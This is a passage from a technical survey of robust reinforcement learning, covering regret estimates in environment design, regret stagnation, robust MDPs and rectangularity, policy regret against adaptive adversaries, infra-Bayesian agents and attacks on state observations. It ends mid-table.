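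A designer could find out how well an agent can do on each task by training a separate policy on it. A method called FARR does this, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it requires a lot of training if solving even one task takes many interactions.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) examines two common estimates of regret that take less computation. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the agent does better than it predicted, but in a very hard maze the agent will more often do worse. MaxMC compares the best recorded return with the agent's predictions, so it is informative only if at least one attempt went well. Both tend to give higher scores to mazes that the agent already solves most of the time.

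Their own estimate uses the value $V(s)$, the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ under its current policy. For a deterministic task and an exact value function, an attempt that visits states $s_0, s_1, \ldots$ and collects rewards $r_0, r_1, \ldots$ gives

$$G(\pi;\theta) \ge \max_t \Big[\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big] - V(s_0).$$

The bound holds because another policy could repeat the first $t$ actions and then continue as the agent normally does. Ignoring discounting, suppose the agent's expected return is 0.3 at the start and it happens to reach a state where its expected return is 0.8. A return of 0.8 must be achievable, so regret is at least 0.5, even if this attempt later fails.

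In practice the value function is learned and may be too optimistic, so an unsolvable maze can get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. This also excludes solvable mazes that the agent hasn't managed yet, so part of the original problem remains.

Mead and colleagues also address the difficulty of producing hard mazes. A random maze with a key and a locked door usually has a way round the door, so the agent can ignore the key. Mazes that require the key are rare, and methods that rely on random generation find too few of them as the grid grows. They instead train a generator that builds only the part of the maze that comes into the agent's view. The generator gets feedback throughout the attempt rather than a single score at the end. Combined with the new regret estimate, it consistently outperformed existing methods, especially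 in large mazes.

### When the worst tasks cannot be improved

Even accurately measured regret can mislead training if the agent cannot tell in time which task it faces. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. Choosing an end by coin toss earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both mazes, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

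The class also contains ordinary mazes that the agent can learn to solve. The agent gets a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its regret in these mazes is at most 0.9.

| Policy | Regret, each T-maze | Highest regret, ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin in T-mazes, solve the others | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin in T-mazes, fail the others | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

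Both policies are minimax regret policies. An adversary that maximises regret ends up choosing each T-maze half of the time and never selects an ordinary maze, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to solve ordinary mazes may never do so. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The theorem from Dennis and colleagues, that minimax regret succeeds wherever success is possible, doesn't apply here because it assumes that a single policy can succeed in all those cases, and no policy solves both T-mazes reliably.

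The guarantee against goal misgeneralisation weakens in the same way. For partially observable tasks, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret has an average return within $\varepsilon + g(\Lambda)$ of the best available under the deployment distribution $\Lambda$, where

$$g(\Lambda) = \min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda'} G(\pi;\Lambda') - \min_{\pi} G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

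The first term is the smallest achievable worst-case regret, and the second is the regret that no policy can avoid under $\Lambda$ itself. If the agent meets only ordinary mazes after deployment, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The theorem then allows a shortfall of 1, which guarantees nothing when the highest possible return is 0.9.

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter standard, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which continues after the first equilibrium:

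1. Find a minimax regret policy and the tasks that the adversary selects against it.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour after every history of observations and actions that it could encounter in those tasks.
3. Remove those tasks from the adversary's options, and minimise the largest regret on the rest by changing only behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until the adversary has selected every task at some stage.

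In the example, the first stage commits the agent to the coin toss in the T-mazes. The second trains it on the ordinary mazes, where it sees something different and so is free to learn. Beukman and colleagues prove that the policy stays minimax regret throughout, that its regret on tasks from earlier stages doesn't change, and that no stage raises the largest regret on the remaining tasks. The resulting policy may still not be the best possible on those remaining tasks, because some of them may share histories with earlier tasks.

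The ReMiDi algorithm keeps a series of buffers and rejects tasks that the agent couldn't distinguish from those in an earlier buffer. In experiments, both ReMiDi and PLR had access to exact regret. When T-mazes were available, PLR trained on almost nothing else and did poorly in ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi soon moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test set. In another experiment, the adversary could blindfold the agent. PLR chose blindfolded tasks nearly every time, but its agents still solved many test mazes, so stagnating on one kind of task doesn't always ruin the policy.

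The result depended on the training method in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1, but these rewards are ten times as large when the adversary hides the answer. Random guessing then has a regret of about 19.7. Regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible, so a policy can ignore a visible answer and still minimise its maximum regret. PLR's agents essentially guessed in both cases. ReMiDi's agents guessed when the answer was hidden but always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

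The last experiment used simulated robots. In some tasks the robot had to walk while a disturbance altered its actions. In others it had to perform an arbitrary action it had no way of knowing, for a large reward or penalty. The table shows the average returns after training for walking without disturbances.

| Training method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, highest regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
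| PLR, lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and say that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that in some of those benchmarks, one policy can do well on every task. Inaccurate regret estimates also limit stagnation, because they keep the adversary from concentrating on tasks whose regret can't be reduced. More accurate estimates should therefore help when the agent can observe what it needs, as in the cheese mazes, but may increase stagnation when it can't.

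ReMiDi has to determine whether a given history could have occurred in an earlier task. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their experiments, but it would be hard to do in a realistic environment.

### Choosing tasks the agent sometimes solves

Some recent methods select tasks by learnability instead of regret. A task that the agent solves with probability $p$ has a learnability of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score because of findings by Rutherford and colleagues, who trained agents on the tasks with the highest learnability.

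Learnability avoids some of the problems with regret. With a hidden answer, the 64-lever game has a learnability of only about 0.015, so it would not dominate training. But a T-maze where the agent tosses a coin scores 0.25, the highest possible, although there is nothing to learn from it. Learnability can also be too low. If a mouse always runs to the corner and misses the cheese, its success rate is zero, so the maze's learnability is zero too, even though the mouse's regret is large and it could easily do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

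Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, extend learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes. They score a task by the standard deviation of the agent's returns on it, and give that score a lower weight if the agent's average return on the task is far from the average over all tasks in the buffer.

They also take up a weakness of the whole approach, which is that the earlier guarantees hold only if training reaches an equilibrium. PAIRED trains neural networks for both the agent and the adversary, and nothing ensures that they settle down. Monette and colleagues replace the adversary's network with a list of probabilities $y(\theta)$, one for each of $N$ tasks, and solve

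$$\min_{\pi}\max_{y}\ \sum_{\theta} y(\theta)\,G(\pi;\theta) + \tau H(y).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the entropy of the probabilities, which rises as they become more even, and $\tau > 0$ sets its weight. Without a lower limit on the probabilities, the adversary's best reply makes each one proportional to $e^{G(\pi;\theta)/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a T-maze with regret 1 is then about 2.7 times as likely as an ordinary maze with regret 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing ordinary mazes while the agent still fails them. The entropy term adds at most $\tau \ln N$ to the largest regret, or about 0.07 for 1,000 tasks and $\tau = 0.01$.

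The entropy term also gives the adversary a unique best reply, which changes smoothly as the agent learns. Monette and colleagues prove that if the adversary learns much faster than the agent, then at some point in training the policy is nearly stationary, meaning that small changes to its parameters would barely improve the objective. When the tolerance for deviating from stationarity is small, halving it multiplies their bound on the number of iterations by about 16. The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of tasks, a policy that always gives every action a nonzero probability, and an adversary that gives every task at least some minimum probability.

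A stationary policy need not be a minimax regret policy. A network can reach a point where no small change to its parameters helps but very different parameters would do much better, so the theorem does not limit the agent's largest regret. The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem's assumptions. For example, in most of the experiments it replaces low-scoring tasks with new ones during training.

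Monette and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks, with ten training runs for each method. In Minigrid, a maze environment where regret can be calculated exactly, they also measured performance on the solvable mazes where each agent did worst. The version that used exact regret did much better on those mazes than any other method. In the two harder benchmarks, XLand-Minigrid and Craftax, regret has to be estimated, and using learnability instead gave the best results in both. The convergence theorem doesn't hold for learnability.

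## What changes when the adversary acts during the task rather than before it?

Suppose an agent goes through two rooms. Each room has unmarked left and right doors, with a prize worth 1 behind one of them. The agent opens one door per room and sees the result of the first choice before making the second. If the class contains only the two tasks in which the prize is on the same side in both rooms, the agent should guess at random in the first room and choose the side that had the prize in the second. It then earns 1.5 on average in either task. No policy can guarantee a higher average, because the first choice is always a guess.

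If an adversary can move the prize after the first room and before the second, the same policy still wins half the time in the first room but never in the second, so it earns 0.5 on average. An agent that tosses a coin in each room earns 1 on average, whatever the adversary does.

| Policy | Prize stays on the same side | Prize changes sides |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, then go to the side that won | 1.5 | 0.5 |
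| Toss a coin in each room | 1 | 1 |

The policy with the best uniform guarantee over the original two tasks is therefore the less robust one. Intermediate policies don't avoid this trade-off. If the agent goes to the winning side with probability $r$, it earns $0.5 + r$ when the prize stays and $1.5 - r$ when it moves, so changing $r$ raises one payoff by as much as it lowers the other.

### Robust Markov decision processes

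A robust MDP replaces the single transition function of an MDP with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, from which an adversary chooses in order to lower the agent's return. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare versions of this model that differ in what the adversary and the agent may do. If the adversary chooses once and the dynamics then stay fixed, the agent's objective is

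$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ V(\pi; P).$$

If the adversary chooses afresh at each step, it becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P_0, P_1, \ldots \in \mathcal{P}}\ V(\pi; P_0, P_1, \ldots).$$

The second value can't be higher than the first, because an adversary who can change the dynamics can also leave them unchanged. In the two rooms, the first value is 1.5 and the second is 1.

The usual way to calculate a worst case is to work backwards from the end. Let $u(s)$ be the best return that the agent can guarantee from state $s$, let $\phi(a)$ be the probability with which it takes action $a$, and let $\mathcal{P}_s$ contain the adversary's options in that state. The robust Bellman equation is

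$$u(s) = \max_{\phi}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \phi(a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\, u(s')\Big].$$

The worst cases are nested, since each $u(s')$ on the right already accounts for the worst that can happen later. Without discounting, the second room is worth 1/2 and the first is worth 1/2 plus the value of the second, so 1 again.

With discounting, the equation has exactly one solution. A computer can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, which multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$ each time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 repetitions make the error at least a hundred times smaller.

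### Rectangularity

The nested equation takes the worst case in each state separately. That makes sense if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, a condition called rectangularity. The original two-room class isn't rectangular, because a prize on the left in the first room forces a prize on the left in the second. The smallest rectangular class that contains both tasks also contains the two tasks in which the prize changes sides, which is why the nested equation gives 1 instead of 1.5.

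There are two common versions of the condition. Under S-rectangularity, the adversary makes a separate choice for each state, but one choice covers all the actions available there. Under SA-rectangularity, it makes a separate choice for each pair of state and action, as if it saw the action before responding. In the two rooms, the difference is whether the adversary places the prize before or after the agent picks a door:

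| Adversary's power | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Picks one side for both rooms | 1.5 |
| Picks a side in each room before the agent opens a door (S-rectangular) | 1 |
| Picks a side in each room after seeing which door the agent opens (SA-rectangular) | 0 |

Wang and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a shop that orders stock every day. An S-rectangular adversary can make the distribution of demand depend on the current stock, but not on the latest order. An SA-rectangular adversary can make demand low after every large order and high after every small one. Customers don't usually behave like that, so a policy that guards against it may be needlessly cautious.

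The SA-rectangular case is the easiest to solve. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that the nested equation is valid in this case. The two objectives then agree, because the worst response to a given action in a given state is the same on every visit and an adversary gains nothing by changing the dynamics between visits. Some fixed rule that assigns one action to each state is optimal, so the agent needs neither memory nor randomisation.

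In 2013, Wiesemann and co-authors obtained a similar result for S-rectangular sets that are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. The two objectives still agree and the agent still doesn't need memory, but it may have to randomise, like the agent that tosses a coin at the doors.

Without rectangularity, the nested equation can give too low a value, and the exact problem can be very hard to solve. For example, Lutz and colleagues turn a logic puzzle into a set of tasks, where the adversary picks one task at the start and has to keep to it. The best return is the same in every task, so for an agent that sees only the current state and can't randomise, maximising the worst return is as hard as minimising the largest regret.

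### What each side knows

Rectangularity doesn't always make the nested equation valid. Suppose the agent enters the same room repeatedly, and each visit counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A prize is always behind the same one of two doors, but the agent doesn't know which. The nested equation gives half a prize per visit, or 5 in total. An agent with memory guesses once and wins on every later visit, for a total of 9.5. The class is S-rectangular, since the adversary makes a choice in only one state, but the equation doesn't account for what the agent can learn.

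The equation becomes correct if the adversary can also use mixtures. The adversary then fixes the probability that the prize is on the left, and the prize's position is redrawn at random before each visit. The adversary's best choice is 1/2, which leaves the agent nothing to learn, so 5 is the right answer.

The nested equation fails in a different way for an agent that can't randomise. It gives the agent a value of 0, because in each separate visit the adversary can put the prize behind the door the agent is going to open last. But if the prize never moves, the agent can alternate between left and right and win every other visit. To do this, it only needs to keep count of its visits, without remembering the results.

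Wang and colleagues examine 36 combinations of this kind. The agent and the adversary may each use the full history, only the current state and time, or only the current state. The nested equation holds in all but five combinations.

| Adversary's options | Agent | Where the nested equation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| SA-rectangular | With or without randomisation | Nowhere |
| S-rectangular and convex | May randomise | Nowhere |
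| S-rectangular, not convex | May randomise | The dynamics are fixed, but the agent can use time or history |
| S-rectangular | Can't randomise | The agent can use more information than the adversary |

The counterexamples all rely on the agent being able to learn something about the adversary from a well-chosen series of actions. When the dynamics are fixed and unknown, a proposed policy learns from its history and approaches the best possible performance as the effective horizon grows.

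The right model therefore depends on why the designer is unsure about the environment. If the real environment is an MDP with unknown but stable transition probabilities, an adversary who chooses once is appropriate. If hidden variables influence what happens, the dynamics may seem to depend on the past, and Wang and colleagues recommend an adversary who can use the full history.

### Regret when the adversary reacts

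So far the agent's designer has known the adversary's options. In online learning, the agent starts without that knowledge and improves over many rounds while the adversary reacts to it. Let $x_t$ be the agent's action in round $t$. The reward $r_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$ may depend on every action up to that point. The usual measure of success is external regret,

$$\max_y\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1},y) - r_t(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1},x_t)\big].$$

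Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this comparison makes little sense when the adversary reacts. It measures the agent against somebody who plays $y$ throughout while the adversary goes on responding to the agent's real actions, and nobody could play like that. They propose policy regret instead, which takes the adversary's reactions to $y$ into account:

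$$\max_y\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y,\ldots,y) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t).$$

In the locking-doors example, policy regret can be much larger than external regret. Suppose an adversary knows which door the agent is more likely to open first and puts the prize behind the other. The agent's actions make no difference after the first round, so its external regret over the remaining rounds is zero. Its policy regret is at least $(T-1)/2$, because its first choice is wrong with probability at least $1/2$ and the other door would have brought a reward in every round. Arora and colleagues use the same construction to prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against every adversary with unlimited memory.

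An algorithm can lower its external regret without learning anything useful. If some action always provokes the adversary into making every action worthless in the next round, an agent that keeps choosing it has almost no external regret, because the fixed actions it is compared with do equally badly in those rounds.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that low policy regret doesn't guarantee low external regret. The prisoner's dilemma provides an example. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points per round, mutual defection earns 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. The opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns $3T$, whereas constant defection would earn only $T + 4$, so over a long game the agent has no policy regret. But its external regret is $2T$, because external regret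 is calculated as if the opponent would have kept cooperating with a defector.

Low policy regret is possible if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ actions. Arora and colleagues convert an ordinary algorithm by making it repeat each action for $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau > m$, and learn from the average reward. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the repeated action, so the agent finds out what that action earns when played constantly. If the original algorithm has external regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

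$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer blocks reduce the harm caused by the adversary's memory of earlier blocks, but they leave the learner fewer opportunities to learn. When $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt{J}$, the best block length is of order $T^{1/3}$ and policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would be divided into blocks of 100, with policy regret of 0.01 per round, compared with external regret of 0.001 per round for the original algorithm. A short memory helps the learner because the consequences of a mistake wear off.

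### When the dynamics change between episodes

In reinforcement learning, a round can be a whole episode, and the adversary may change the transition probabilities from one episode to the next. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight and proves that, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, its regret can be as large as the order of

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H K},\ K\big\}.$$

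Regret per episode may therefore not start to fall until $K$ exceeds $2^H$, which is about a billion for 30 steps. This holds even when the number of actions is constant and the number of states is proportional to $H$.

A variant of the combination lock shows how such small tasks can be so hard. The agent enters one binary digit at each of $H$ steps, and is always in one of two states, depending on whether all its digits so far were right. In every episode, the adversary swaps the two states' appearance at random at every step except the last, so the agent learns only at the end whether the whole code was right. A fixed policy that enters the correct code succeeds every time, but finding it takes of the order of $2^H$ episodes. Without the swaps, the agent could explore the states one by one and soon work out the code.

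Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, explain when changing dynamics make learning harder. They use a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which weighs the regret of a decision against what the agent learns from it. Let $f^M(\pi)$ be the mean reward of policy $\pi$ under model $M$, let $\pi_M$ be the best policy for $M$, and let $\bar{M}$ be a reference model. The coefficient is

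$$\mathrm{dec}_c(\mathcal{M},\bar{M}) = \min_{p}\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\big[f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi) - c\,D^2\big(M(\pi),\bar{M}(\pi)\big)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution from which the agent draws its policy, and $D$ (the Hellinger distance) measures how much the observations would differ under the two models. The coefficient is large if the agent can lose a lot under some model without seeing anything that distinguishes that model from $\bar{M}$. The parameter $c$ sets the value of information.

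When one unknown model applies throughout, the coefficient of the class $\mathcal{M}$ governs the best achievable regret. Foster and colleagues prove that when an adversary picks a new model in each round, the coefficient of the convex hull of $\mathcal{M}$ governs it instead, with $\bar{M}$ set to the least favourable reference model. The convex hull contains all mixtures of the models, and the agent faces such a mixture when the adversary draws a model at random in every round. If the coefficient of the convex hull is $b/c$ for some constant $b$, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{bT\log N}$ for $N$ possible policies. Regret that grows more slowly than $T$ is achievable exactly when the coefficient shrinks like some power of $1/c$.

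When an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions and there are no states, a mixture of reward functions is another reward function, so the class is already convex and the adversary's freedom makes the problem little harder. But a mixture of MDPs is generally not an MDP. In the lock, each episode alone is easy to explore, but the mixture gives no feedback until the last step. Foster and colleagues show that for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, the coefficient of the mixtures is exponentially larger than that of the class. This result recovers the lower bounds in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022).

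The agent can do better if it can recognise each task quickly. In *Adversarial Online Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Mehta (2023) let an adversary choose one of $M$ MDPs in each of $K$ episodes, as when a clinic sees patients with different variants of a virus in no particular order. They measure regret against the best policy for each episode's task. If the tasks are too similar, earlier episodes hardly help and regret grows in proportion to $K$.

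Their algorithm assumes that any two tasks have at least one state and action at which the transition probabilities differ by at least $\lambda$ in total. It spends the start of each episode working out which task this is, and then uses the data from earlier episodes of the same task. Ignoring other factors, its regret is of order

$$\frac{K}{\lambda^2} + \sqrt{MK}.$$

The first term accounts for identifying the task, which the agent must do in every episode. This term is 25 times as large with $\lambda = 0.1$ as with $\lambda = 0.5$. The second term accounts for learning the tasks, and its average per episode shrinks to zero over time. The agent must also be able to reach the revealing state from any starting state, or else the adversary can start it where it can never find out which task it faces.

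### Models that leave part of the task open

If matching the best fixed policy in hindsight takes too long, the agent can aim for the return it could have guaranteed against the worst opponent. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* adopts this standard, and its algorithm has regret of order $K^{2/3}$. But the standard can be very weak. In the lock with changing states, an opponent who may act at every step can always treat the current state as the wrong one, so the guaranteed return is zero and every agent meets the standard.

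How weak the guarantee is depends on how much freedom the model gives the adversary. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies agents with many candidate models, each of which fixes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. A household robot, for example, might describe its own arm with ordinary probabilities but place only loose limits on what the people around it will do. The paper is part of infra-Bayesianism, a line of research that replaces the single probability distribution in a Bayesian hypothesis with a set of distributions.

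Formally, an imprecise model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. In each round, nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened. The value of an action is its expected reward in the worst case,

$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu\in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)],$$

and the agent's regret for $M$ over $T$ rounds is

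$$\max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\Big).$$

Several models can be true at once. If the regret is small for all of them, the agent gets nearly as much reward as the most favourable true model guarantees, so it doesn't have to treat a harmless environment as hostile.

This resolves the conflict in the two-room example when there are many rooms. Suppose the agent can choose left, right or a coin toss, and considers three models: the prize is always on the left, always on the right, or may be anywhere. The agent can guarantee 1 prize per room under either of the first two models, and an average of 1/2 under the third. It can guess in the first room, then keep choosing the side where the prize was until the prize moves, and toss a coin in every room after that. On average over 100 rooms, it earns 99.5 if the prize never moves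 and at least 49.5 if an adversary moves it. Its regret is at most half a prize under each model, however many rooms there are.

Appel and Kosoy prove general results of this kind with a version of the decision-estimation coefficient for imprecise models. If this coefficient shrinks like some power of its error tolerance, and the agent can predict well enough, regret per round tends to zero at a polynomial rate. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves such a rate.

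The predictions come from an algorithm that works like a betting market. Each model has a bettor who makes money if the model is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the set the model allows. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning, so the forecasts can't stay wrong for long. With $N$ models, the total forecasting error (in squared Hellinger distance) is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 models and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 12, however many rounds there are.

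For robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and returns scaled to be at most about 1, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of order

$$\sqrt{H^2S^3AT},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. On the same scale, the earlier bound was of order $H(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The new bound grows more slowly with $T$ but faster with $S$, so it is smaller only when $T$ exceeds about $S^7A$. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is 20 million episodes. They also improve the bound for robust linear bandits, a class of problems without states, where regret now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of its square. Neither result comes with an efficient algorithm.

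Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, reach the $\sqrt{K}$ rate against a stronger benchmark, with an agent that never sees its opponent's moves. In Appel and Kosoy's robust MDPs, the adversary may respond to the action the agent has just taken, so the guaranteed return at the unsigned doors is 0. In Liu and colleagues' games, both players move at the same time, so the guaranteed return is 1/2. The benchmark also depends only on how the opponent actually behaved in each state, so if the opponent never changes its policy, the agent has to match the best reply to that policy.

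Earlier methods for these games could not improve on $K^{2/3}$ because they estimated future losses separately in each state. Suppose a state has a loss of 0 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. The average loss is still only 0.01 at the end, so an agent that relies on it hardly responds to the change. An agent that gives less weight to old data responds sooner, but its estimates are noisier.

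Liu and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps a large collection of complete predictions for all states, each with its own policy, and shifts weight between them according to how well they fit the results. Its regret is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$. The collection can contain up to $(HK+1)^S$ predictions, or about $10^{30}$ for 10 states and $HK = 1{,}000$, so the algorithm proves that this rate is possible but is not practical to use.

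### Small experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It handles only problems without states. When they gave it a single precise hypothesis, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In one experiment, the agent chose between two arms of a slot machine. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed a payout probability of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had paid out more for a long time, because an adversary could lower the first arm's probability once the agent switched. Aryal and colleagues compared the agent with Bayesian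 agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

The agent's rule maximises the worst return, which is not the same as minimising the largest regret. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, always pulling the second arm gives an expected regret of 0.3 per step. An agent that pulled the first arm 3/8 of the time would never have an expected regret above about 0.19 per step, but its guaranteed return would be slightly lower.

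In another experiment, one arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the 70% arm was a trap that also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considered the worst case over safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents assigned a probability to each.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
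| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made its median regret about a hundred times larger. The Bayesian agent also didn't need an accurate prior to be careful. The regrets imply that a wrong choice adds an average of 9.6 to regret in a risky world and 0.4 in a safe one. An agent that knows which arm gives a reward more often should therefore avoid that arm if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above about 4%.

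The last experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy instead of its actions. One box contains 1 dollar. A second, closed box contains 10 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, an agent that always takes only the closed box earns $10\alpha$ on average, and one that always takes both earns $1 + 10(1-\alpha)$. Taking only the closed box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and the agent switched to doing so at that point. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time, and they leave extending it to problems with several steps to future work.

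## Why can changed observations defeat an agent that succeeds on every task?

An agent that follows a truthful sign has zero regret whichever of the two doors hides the prize. Suppose an adversary can turn the sign to point to the empty room before the agent reads it. The prize doesn't move, but the agent now opens the wrong door every time. Its success on the original two tasks doesn't protect it, because that success depended on the sign being truthful.

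A more cautious agent might follow the sign with probability $q$ and open the other door otherwise. It succeeds with probability $q$ when the sign is true and $1-q$ when the sign is false.

| Probability of following the sign | Success, true sign | Success, turned sign | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two success rates always add up to 1, so the best success rate an agent can guarantee is 1/2, and to get this guarantee it gives up half of its normal success. That is a large loss if attacks are rare. When the adversary manages to turn only one sign in ten, an agent that always follows the sign still succeeds 90% of the time.

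### A model of false observations

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model this kind of attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may display when the true state is $s$. The adversary picks $\hat{s}$ from this set, the agent acts as if it were in $\hat{s}$, and the environment responds to that action from $s$. For a sensor with limited error, $B(s)$ would contain the states close to $s$.

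The value of a fixed policy under the strongest attack satisfies

$$\tilde{V}_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}_\pi(s')\big].$$

The adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP in which the actions are the states the adversary can display and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. It is easy to solve when the number of states is small.

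Choosing the policy is harder. In a robust MDP, where the adversary changes the dynamics, the agent sees the true state and can respond to each state separately. When the adversary changes the observations instead, the agent must choose one way of acting for each observed state, and the adversary chooses which true states produce that observation.

The attack therefore creates partial observability in a problem that had none. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, add that it changes the dynamics from the agent's point of view. At the doors, going left when the sign pointed left used to lead to the prize, but now it leads to an empty room, even though the rooms haven't changed. Once the adversary fixes a rule for what it displays, the agent faces an ordinary partially observable problem. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard model of such problems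 has fixed observation probabilities, so it cannot represent an adversary who picks the worst display for the agent's policy.

### No policy is best from every state

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is at least as good as any other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no such policy when an adversary controls the observations, at least among policies without memory.

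Their example has three states in a ring. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving the first state or for staying in the second or third, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its maximum return is 100. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time. The table shows each policy's return under the strongest attack.

| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
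|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
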